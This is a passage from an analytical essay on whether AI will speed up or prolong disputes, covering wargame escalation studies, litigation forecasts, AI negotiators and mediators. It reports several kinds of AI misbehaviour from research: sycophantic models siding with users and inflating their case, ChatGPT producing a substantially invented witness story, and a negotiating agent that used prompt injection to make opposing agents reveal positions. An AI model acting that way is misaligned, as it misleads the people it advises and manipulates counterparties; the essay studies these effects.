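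A model's instructions and settings also affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter ran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and stopped its nuclear actions. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Anyone who uses such a model can make either change for free.

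Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. If restraint made a country lose, its government might remove the instruction. A rival could also give its model the opposite instruction.

Even the language of the question can change the advice. The game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) sets a country with nuclear weapons against one without them after nine rounds of worsening conflict. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The game is a poor guide to how often a model would advise a real strike, because launching wins immediately and the other side can't retaliate. But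 since only the language varied, the difference is a warning for any ministry that tests a system in English and uses it in another language.

### Advice on real countries

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used real countries instead of invented ones. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recommended what the country in each one should do. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

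In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Strikes made up less than 2% of every model's answers. The combined rate averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a sample of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those about China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

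The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A minister who disliked the first answer could ask again until the system recommended what the minister already wanted to do. The minister would then be more confident but no better informed, and confidence on both sides eliminates the range of deals both would accept.

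Some models seemed hostile to arms control when they could only choose between cooperating and not cooperating. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, declined to cooperate with agreements in 72% of answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined in 69%. When a small follow-up let models reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. A diplomat would probably propose the same, and good monitoring would make such conditions easier to check.

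Jensen and colleagues didn't have human experts answer the same questions as the models, so their results don't show whether the models are more dangerous than the people they would advise. They cite a 2024 wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That comparison is more useful than a model's score alone, but the wargame tested models that are now old.

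### AI inside governments

Elbaum and Panter reported in July 2025 that American national security agencies had begun to use language models, including business versions of ChatGPT, and that developers were building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. For instance, an officer could give a model reports of Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. This doesn't show that AI advice has changed a decision in a crisis.

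Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise rules out an AI launching a missile by itself, but AI could still write the intelligence summary and the list of options that a president sees. Jensen and colleagues warn that nuclear threats may come to seem more normal if every list includes one.

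How much this matters depends on whether officials defer to AI advisers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and finds the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. This suggests that training helps. But the paper warns that standard procedures could call for more trust in a system than its accuracy justifies, so even a well-trained officer might follow bad advice.

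## Does better information make disputes settle sooner?

Governments have few past wars to learn from, but courts decide thousands of similar cases and record the results. An AI trained on those records could show both sides of a lawsuit how it is likely to end. People who expect AI to calm disputes rely heavily on this possibility, because parties who agree about the likely result can usually settle.

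In the homeowner's £100,000 claim against the builder, their estimates of the homeowner's chance of winning, 60% and 40%, left no room for a deal once a trial cost each side only £5,000. Suppose both now see a forecast they trust, which puts that chance at 50%. The homeowner will accept anything above £45,000 and the builder will pay anything up to £55,000. Sharing an estimate is enough to restore the settlement range that cheap advocacy removed, even though the forecast doesn't show who would win.

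The less a trial costs, though, the closer the two sides' estimates have to be for them to settle. If a trial would cost the homeowner and the builder £15,000 each, they can still settle with estimates 30 percentage points apart. At £5,000 each, the estimates can be 10 points apart, and at £500 only one point.

People in real disputes are often much further apart than that. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, surveyed people at hearings in Mexico City's labour court. On average, the workers' side put its chance of winning at 79% and the employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%, which adds up to 147%. A statistical model built on past cases estimated the workers' chance at 41%.

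### Who would pay for a forecast?

Gans models the market for such forecasts. In the model, an independent company sells a perfect prediction of the verdict. A buyer can show the prediction to the other side, which can check that it is genuine.

Suppose first that the homeowner and the builder both put the homeowner's chance of winning at 50%, so they would settle at £50,000. If the homeowner buys the forecast and it predicts a win, the homeowner shows it to the builder and the settlement rises to £100,000. If it predicts a loss, the homeowner would rather keep quiet. But the builder knows that the homeowner bought the forecast and would have shared it if it predicted a win, so the builder infers that it predicted a loss. The builder refuses to pay anything and the homeowner drops the claim.

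Buying the forecast therefore gives the homeowner an even chance of £100,000 or nothing, which is worth £50,000 on average, the same as settling without it. The builder would also disclose good news, and staying silent would reveal bad news. Since neither side gains from buying the forecast, they settle without it.

The forecast can affect the deal even if nobody buys it. Suppose a trial would cost the builder £15,000 and the homeowner £5,000. Without a forecast, they settle at £55,000 because the builder pays extra to avoid its higher trial costs. With a forecast, the homeowner would drop the claim half the time, and the builder's average payment would fall to £52,500. The builder would pay up to £2,500 for the forecast. If its price is £2,000, Gans's formula gives a settlement of £53,500, because both sides do better by settling before the forecast is bought and saving the fee.

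When the two sides disagree about the likely outcome, both are willing to pay for a forecast. In the earlier example, a trial costs each side £5,000 and their estimates are 60% and 40%. Each side expects the forecast to favour it about as often as a trial would, and the forecast would save it the cost of the trial, so each would pay up to £5,000 for it. Once either side buys the forecast, they no longer disagree and the case ends without a trial.

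However, each side would prefer the other to pay for the forecast. Gans gets a clear answer only when one side's trial costs are well above the other's, because the seller can then set a price that only that side will accept. When the costs are equal, as they are here, there is no guarantee that anyone buys. The two sides could split the price, which Gans mentions but does not model. Optimistic parties may also buy forecasts to seek better terms in cases they would have settled anyway, so strong sales wouldn't show that forecasts were preventing trials.

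### Advice that only one side sees

In this model, the builder can learn something from the homeowner's silence because the builder knows that the homeowner has a forecast and could prove what it predicts. Gans also assumes that neither side has private information. Gans expects the main results to hold if the forecast is imperfect, but concedes that the two sides would no longer be sure of each other's beliefs.

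When a homeowner asks an AI advocate about the chance of winning a dispute with a builder, the builder doesn't know what the homeowner asked, or how often. If the first answer is 30%, the homeowner can leave out an awkward email and ask again until the answer is 70%. The builder can't tell that the homeowner is withholding the 30%. Showing the builder the 70% won't help much, because the builder will suspect that the homeowner picked the best of several answers.

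Private advice could still lead to a settlement if it were accurate. If the homeowner's AI and the builder's AI both estimate that the homeowner has a 50% chance of winning, the settlement range returns even though neither side has disclosed anything. This seems more realistic than a market in perfect forecasts, but the two AIs would have to reach similar estimates from different evidence. Suppose the builder has a photograph showing that the homeowner's own plumber caused some of the damage. The builder's AI will rightly give the homeowner a lower chance than the homeowner's AI does. Sharing the photograph would narrow the disagreement, but the builder may want to save it for the trial, much as Japan kept its war plans from Russia.

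### How well can AI predict a lawsuit?

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) sampled 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states. They used a language model to extract information from each filing, matched each case with similar earlier ones and trained a statistical model on the older cases. The statistical model then forecast whether the plaintiff in each newer case would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record at the time.

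The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. When it put the chance of a win or a loss above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it did so for only about one document in twenty.

Those confident forecasts may not prevent many disputes. Only about a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases end because nobody contests them, for example when a defendant never replies. Adding details about the facts, the judge and the law firms did not improve forecasts for the hardest cases.

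Among cases of similar length, the forecasts also became no more certain as filings accumulated. The parties may learn things that never reach the court file, but the result counts against the hope that longer AI-written briefs will help everyone predict the outcome sooner.

These forecasts also don't quite match what a negotiator needs to know. Correctly predicting a settlement counts as a success for the model, but a homeowner considering an offer needs to know what would happen without a settlement. Some settlements appear in court records only as dismissals, so the researchers counted them as losses. A current AI that read the whole file might predict outcomes better, and Lera and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on how predictable lawsuits are.

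Language models have also been tested directly, though in an unusual court. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every case argued on its merits in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual accuracy measures overstated how well they did.

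Lera and colleagues conclude that prediction helps least where people are most uncertain. This is true of picking the winner, but an honest estimate of 50% is enough to settle the homeowner's case if both sides believe it. However, a homeowner who feels sure of winning can easily dismiss that estimate as a sign that the AI doesn't know the case.

### The same file, read by both sides

People can disagree about a case even when they have identical information. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant to negotiate a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students in each pair read the same 27-page case file and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading it. They earned a reward for guessing close to the actual award of $30,560.

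The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and each student lost $5,000 of the imaginary money for every five minutes without a deal. The results counted towards their grades. Before negotiating, the students in about half the pairs read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in their own.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
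| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only ten pairs failed to settle, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but earlier work is consistent with the result. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators facing a costly strike had self-serving ideas of a fair deal. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) found that pairs with more biased predictions were less likely to settle. Merely telling people about the bias made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

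An AI advocate could ask every client to do this exercise, or write the list itself in seconds. But the students wrote their own lists, and a client may find an AI's list easier to ignore. The exercise also left an average gap of nearly 5% of the claim, which was small compared with the legal fees in the experiment but would be too wide for two people whose trial would cost only £500 each.

### Forecasts in a working court

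Sadka and colleagues tested forecasts in Mexico City lawsuits by dismissed workers seeking severance pay from their employers. They built a prediction tool from past cases and randomly chose which current cases would receive its forecasts. At the hearings for those cases, an assistant handed out a sheet with the likely outcomes and payments and spent about five minutes explaining it.

In the first round, about 11% of cases with a forecast settled that day, compared with 6% of cases without one. In the second round, which covered first hearings, the figures were about 20% and 16%, a difference that chance could more easily explain.

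Across both rounds, the forecast raised same-day settlements by about 13 percentage points when the worker was there to receive it and had almost no effect when the worker was absent. About three and a half years later, the difference for workers who had attended was still 11 points. The forecast had therefore produced extra settlements instead of just speeding up ones that would have happened anyway.

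Workers attended only 18% of the time, and their lawyers apparently didn't pass the forecast on. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, who typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of any payment. A lawyer with many cases can wait for a large award in one of them, but someone who has just lost a job may need a smaller sum now. In a third round, the researchers gave forecasts to workers who had not yet filed a case. Of those who received no forecast, 39% settled within two months, and the forecast raised that share by about six percentage points.

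This is strong evidence that forecasts can settle disputes. It also suggests that AI may have an advantage over those lawyers, because it can give a forecast directly to the person who decides whether to settle. But these forecasts came from researchers working with the court, and in the first round both sides received the same sheet. An employer has less reason to believe a forecast from a worker's chatbot. The improvement was also modest, and most cases with a forecast did not settle that day.

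### Chatbots that take the user's side

An AI adviser's developer has a reason to keep users happy, even though the adviser doesn't take 30% of the award. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

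The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
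|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The second experiment replicated the first, with smaller effects. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which may help explain why its users were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Even so, they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

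Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, so their results don't show that people would be more conciliatory without AI. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. The Legal Ombudsman, meanwhile, found that AI discouraged complaints more often than it encouraged them.

Legal advice has a similar problem. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 461 cases based on real Chinese and American rulings. In each case, the model interviewed a simulated client who knew only their own version of events. They could exchange up to ten messages before the model wrote a legal analysis, which AI graders compared with the court's findings. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the relevant facts but scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

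In one case, a client wanted an unpaid performance bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, but it built its analysis on the client's theory of unpaid wages without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, though some of it may just be weak legal reasoning. A clearer test would be to give the same model each side of a dispute in turn and add up its estimates of each side's chance of winning. A total far above 100% would point to sycophancy.

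The models also did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk, while their performance dropped less with clients who challenged them. The people who most need an independent opinion may therefore be the least likely to get one.

Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears claims from dismissed workers, tested ChatGPT by telling it he had been dismissed and giving it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes it produced an application and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story", according to Dynamic Business' *AI-written Fair Work claims are surging* (2026). It also suggested he could expect between A$15,000 and A$40,000.

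One test can't show how often this happens, and Hatcher had no real claim to check the figure against. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that he also welcomed AI's ability to tell dismissed workers about their rights and the 21-day deadline. But a worker who has read that a claim is worth at least A$15,000 may turn down a reasonable offer of A$8,000.

### What bad encouragement costs the client

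Encouragement can prevent a settlement even if advocacy gets no cheaper. With trial costs of £15,000 each, the homeowner and the builder could settle despite estimates of 60% and 40%. Suppose each then consults a flattering AI, and the homeowner's estimate rises to 70% while the builder's falls to 30%. The homeowner now won't take less than £55,000 and the builder won't pay more than £45,000, so they go to trial. If a trial cost only £5,000 each, the gap between them would be £30,000 instead of £10,000.

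Suppose the homeowner's true chance of winning is 50%. Turning down £50,000 and paying £15,000 for a trial leaves the homeowner with £35,000 on average, so the AI that took their side in conversation cost them £15,000. The homeowner's interest here is money, so a loyal advocate would have given the unwelcome estimate and recommended taking the offer. Sycophancy is therefore a failure of loyalty, and more cases would settle if AI were more loyal in this sense.

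Overconfidence sometimes gets a party a better settlement. Suppose the builder accurately estimates the homeowner's chance of winning at 50%, but the homeowner believes it is 70%. If a trial would cost each side £15,000, both would accept a settlement between £55,000 and £65,000. The homeowner would probably get more than with an accurate estimate, because the builder would rather pay than go to trial. If a trial would cost each side £5,000, the same overconfidence would leave no settlement that both would accept. A loyal AI could try to get the higher settlement by giving the homeowner an honest estimate in private and making a bold demand to the builder, though builders would learn to discount such demands.

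Companies will probably get rid of flattering advice sooner than individuals will. An insurer with thousands of claims can compare its AI's forecasts with the results and replace a system that is too optimistic. Someone who sues once in a lifetime can't make that comparison, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the AI that agreed with them. Lera and colleagues also expect frequent litigants to be best able to use forecasts. If only the insurer has accurate estimates, it can offer less to claimants who underrate their cases, while those who overrate theirs still go to trial.

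If one side benefits from delaying a loss, as the tenant does in Loosemore's rent example, an honest forecast won't end the dispute even when both sides believe it.

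## Can AI negotiation and mediation resolve disputes faster?

Two parties who trust the same forecast still have to agree on terms. The homeowner and the builder could settle for anything between £45,000 and £55,000, but each would like to keep the whole £10,000 they save by avoiding a trial. AI could bargain for them or act as a neutral mediator, and some supporters expect it to settle conflicts that people never negotiate today.

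### Why so few conflicts end in a bargain

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the boldest case that AI can resolve disputes faster. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbour could strike a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. Suppose a bakery earns £40 a night from night deliveries, which disturb sleep that a neighbour values at £60. If the bakery has the right to deliver, the neighbour can pay it £50 to stop, and both gain. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the bakery can't offer enough to buy it. The deliveries stop in both cases, and the legal right affects only who ends up richer.

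Now suppose 300 households each lose 20p worth of sleep. The total is still £60, but nobody will spend an evening collecting 20p from each household. Economists call such obstacles transaction costs. They include the cost of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. When these costs are too high, the conflict goes to the council, which bans night deliveries or allows them.

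Krier, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. Each person's agent would learn what that person can tolerate and bargain in the background. A delivery lorry's agent would find that the charge for diesel fumes is higher on a street where an asthmatic child lives, and would pay it or take another route. A neighbour in labour would get a clear road for free. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and set one price for accepting a factory's emissions.

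When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, some would hold out for more money, and the last one to agree could block the deal. Krier proposes that each homeowner privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turn the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same price for everyone. Krier argues that homeowners would then do best to enter their true minimum, because an inflated entry might prevent the deal but couldn't raise their payment.

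That isn't quite right if every owner has to agree, because the owner with the highest minimum then sets the common price. Suppose ten owners have minimums between £5,000 and £20,000. The price must be at least £20,000. If the owner with the highest minimum enters £30,000 instead, and the developer can afford £300,000, each of the ten gets £10,000 more. Krier also suggests charging owners a regular tax on the price they name, which would discourage exaggeration but would also fall on an owner who sincerely hates the plan.

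Krier leaves much to the state. Courts would still enforce agreements, democratic politics would set the starting rights, and nobody would be allowed to bargain over a pandemic weapon. Governments might give poorer people vouchers to pay for an AI agent. Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute at a low price only because they need cash.

Disagreement about starting rights is a bigger difficulty for disputes that reach a tribunal. The bakery and its neighbour know what their rights are, but the tenant and the landlord disagree about who caused the grease in the oven, and therefore about who owes whom. Easier bargaining helps them only if they roughly agree on what an adjudicator would decide. Krier's scheme could also start new disputes, since a resident who puts up with lorries today would have an agent that demands payment from their owners.

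Obadia (2026), whom Krier thanks for comments, sets out a similar vision in the thesis for the Scaling Trust programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). AI agents would act as people's "faithful representatives", negotiating deals and verifying them cheaply. Like Krier's essay, the thesis describes an aim rather than a result.

### Bargaining that never has to stop

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that AI agents will make it cheaper to search, negotiate and write contracts. But they expect new frictions and consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

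One friction is congestion, which employers face when writing a job application with AI takes almost no effort. A landlord with one flat might likewise hear from 500 agents, each also bargaining over 200 other flats, and not know who wants to live there. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for messages or checking identities. They also expect some firms to make their prices harder to compare, and they warn that an agent supplied by a marketplace may steer its user towards whatever benefits the marketplace.

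Another friction is impatience, which directly affects speed. People usually want to stop haggling because they have other things to do, and standard bargaining models use this to explain why talks end. An AI agent is limited by computing power instead of time, so it can start earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027.

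Two agents can exchange 400 offers in a minute, so a persistent agent doesn't have to delay a settlement. It will, though, if its side expects its position to improve with time. The builder's agent might keep talking until the homeowner needs the money, at almost no cost to the builder. The negotiation would then last longer, even though people spent less of their working time on it.

### Deals between AI agents

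In experiments, AI agents that bargain with each other usually reach a deal. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 160 pairs of agents negotiate over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covered five issues and had terms that both sides could accept. The agents agreed in 96.2% of cases, after about six turns.

The deals were poor, though. On average, the agents lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. Deals picked at random from those both sides would accept lost 24.1%, so negotiating achieved little. On one of the five issues, both sides wanted the same thing, but the agents failed to choose it in 76.6% of deals. For example, an employer and a recruit might both prefer a start date in June but settle on August because each assumes the other wants to wait. Human negotiators often make this mistake too. Telling the agents to be honest about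 their priorities made little difference.

Newer models seem better at closing deals. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) tested 18 models, each paired with an AI teammate whose interests conflicted with its own. The most advanced models ended without a deal in 1% of runs, compared with 10% for models that anyone can download. The deals captured 94% of the best possible joint score. This doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem Li and colleagues found, because the teammate was already pushing for a deal close to the best joint score, so a model could score well just by giving in. Models that held firm more often also failed to agree more often.

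An AI advocate can therefore have a high deal rate and still represent its clients badly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, includes cases where no acceptable deal exists and counts any agreement in them as a failure. An agent that accepted £20,000 for the homeowner would end the dispute in seconds, but the homeowner could expect £45,000 from a trial after costs.

The instructions a principal gives an AI negotiator can change how often it reaches a deal and on what terms. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer.

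Warm agents, whose instructions emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often than other agents but got less from each deal. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the sides had several issues to trade, warm agents still earned more overall because they reached agreement more often. A selfish principal would therefore have a good reason to choose a warm agent in those negotiations.

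The best all-round agent prepared at length before making an offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, so failed negotiations were fairly common across the field. The agent that took the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, and then pressed them to offer more. The other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with, which kept it from winning the overall prize.

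In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained over real goods on their behalf without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A dispute might likewise end quickly because someone with a weak agent was content with a poor settlement.

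Aggressive instructions had no significant effect in Project Deal once Anthropic adjusted for sellers' higher asking prices, but dominance helped agents claim more in the competition. The models and markets differed, so we can't yet tell how much toughness helps.

### When people stay involved

People may reject deals their agents could have made. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could ask an AI for advice or let it act for them. They preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but groups gained significantly more only when the delegate was available. The AI was equally capable in both roles, and the gains differed because people filtered its advice.

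People also offer less to an opponent they believe is a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labeled human offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents labeled human and 2.4 to opponents labeled AI. The gap was only slightly smaller, 3.2 against 2.5, when the game presented the AI as a delegate. The builder may therefore offer less to the homeowner's AI than to the homeowner in person, which could prevent a deal when the settlement range is narrow.

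Most of these experiments also involve sales or joint tasks. Someone who doesn't like the price of a used bike can buy another one or walk away. The homeowner has a claim against only one builder, and may be too angry to care about saving £5,000.

### What a mediator adds

A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Mediators try to calm people down, clear up misunderstandings and find trades the parties have missed. They often speak to each side alone, so they can learn things that neither would tell the other.

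In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediators in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has left the other a bad review. Each side divides 100 points among the things it wants.

The buyer put 57 points on a refund and 14 on keeping its review online. The average seller put 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed. If the seller refunds the money and the buyer removes the review, they score 57 and 30, or 87 in total. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, they score 14 and 39, or 53 in total. A mediator who knows both sets of points can propose the better trade without waiting for the parties to stop insulting each other.

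In the experiment, 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some sellers had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 21 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap of seven percentage points would take roughly 800 disputes in each group, so the experiment was too small to show whether the AI mediator helps people settle.

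It did find that sellers' messages became less negative after the AI intervened, while the change after a human mediator intervened was not significant. Another AI model labelled the emotions, though, and it agreed only moderately with people about which messages were angry. The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, pairs with the AI mediator scored somewhat more points together, but this result was borderline.

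The human mediators were crowd workers with a page of instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how AI would do against a professional mediator. In earlier studies that Hale and Gratch review, outside readers judged AI's mediation messages to be better than those written by novices. Those studies tested writing, and a well-written message may still fail to settle a dispute.

### Agreement on a statement

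In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps groups find common ground on political questions that divide them. One model drafts statements from the participants' opinions, and another predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. The participants criticise the best draft, and the system revises it.

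The study took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50% would be a tie.

It also measures how much people liked a statement, not whether they settled a dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper by Tessler and colleagues, explains that common ground means propositions people accept for the sake of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. The landlord and the tenant could both agree that a deposit should cover only real damage and still disagree about the £200.

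An even earlier trial tested an assistant that worked for only one person. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one participant in a divisive online conversation an AI that suggested better ways to phrase each message. The other participant rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. The trial suggests that an advocate can calm a dispute without being neutral, if the person it works for wants that.

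### Arbitrators and online tribunals

Outside the laboratory, the most prominent AI system arbitrates disputes instead of mediating them. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced its launch in November of that year. The system handles two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents. It summarises the case, the parties correct the summary, and the AI then analyses the issues and proposes an outcome. A human arbitrator reviews everything and issues the award.

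The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time on its web page *AI Arbitrator*. It has also said that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised time saving.

The launch figures were forecasts at best. By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had issued no awards, partly because both parties must agree to use it (Quinn Emanuel, *The AI Arbitrator*, 2026). In *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, Simson (2026) found that lawyers were enthusiastic about the idea but reluctant to be the first to use it.

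Their caution is understandable, because an AI's involvement can give the loser a new reason to challenge the outcome. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. In the American case LaPaglia v. Valve, a challenge to an award raised the question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has delegated the job to it. A party that saves 30 days in arbitration may lose far more time in court afterwards. The AAA's human review should reduce this risk, but it also limits the savings.

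Online dispute resolution is older than AI negotiation and mediation tools and doesn't depend on them. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 and takes about 8,800 disputes a year, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. These include small claims under C$5,000, disputes between flat owners and arguments over car accidents. People can start with its online guide, Solution Explorer, and then go through the process at their own pace. The tribunal is good evidence that ordinary people will take a dispute through an online procedure, but its volume of cases doesn't show that AI negotiates or mediates well.

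Moving disputes online hasn't eliminated delays either, though people can evidently like a process that is slower than it should be. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026), the 41 people who responded in June were satisfied with most aspects of the process, while the tribunal wrote that it was taking steps to handle a high volume of claims and improve timeliness.

Agreement also depends on the kind of dispute. In one month of 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 58 claims about intimate images that someone had shared or threatened to share without consent, and none ended in agreement. A person who wants a protection order has little to trade, so even a skilled mediator would probably make no difference.

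In family disputes, by contrast, agreement is common even without AI. Carolino (2025), in *New family law cases in Surrey down by 61 percent*, reports that 68% of families who used consensual dispute resolution in British Columbia's Provincial Court system resolved some or all of their issues. That figure doesn't separate full settlements from partial ones. An AI mediator would have to improve on that result or match it for less money.

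### Parties who gain by waiting

All these systems work best when both parties want the dispute to end. In Loosemore's rent example, the tenant doesn't want this, because even a hopeless challenge leaves them £193 better off after the fee.

Negotiation can still end that dispute early. The delay costs the landlord £240, so both sides do better if the landlord pays the tenant £210 to accept the increase now than if they wait for the tribunal. Two AI agents could work this out in a second, and the public would save the cost of a ruling. But the tenant has received £210 for threatening a hopeless challenge. Once other tenants hear of it, their agents will make the same threat. AI negotiation would shorten each dispute but give people a reason to start more. A landlord with many flats might therefore refuse to pay anyone, and the cases would then go to the tribunal.

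If parties refuse to negotiate, a rule can make mediation compulsory, but it can only require them to attend, not to agree. Attendance means less when an AI attends for someone, because a landlord's agent can join a session and reject every proposal without taking any of the landlord's time. In the Mexico City trials, forecasts made little difference unless the worker was there to hear them. Requiring the parties themselves to take part might therefore achieve more than letting their agents attend for them.

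People may also resist compulsory mediation if the mediator is an AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a political discussion if AI would run it. The reluctance was strongest among those who already distrusted AI. The respondents had not tried a working system, so experience might change their minds.

### Telling a neutral system the truth

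Hale and Gratch's mediator could see both sides' priorities, and the sellers had a reason to state theirs honestly because their bonus of up to $3 depended on what they had said they wanted. A seller in a real dispute might tell the mediator that refusing a refund matters most, then present the refund as a major concession in return for an apology, a deleted review and the cost of postage. A loyal advocate could help make that claim convincing, and the mediator would then unknowingly propose a trade that favors the seller.

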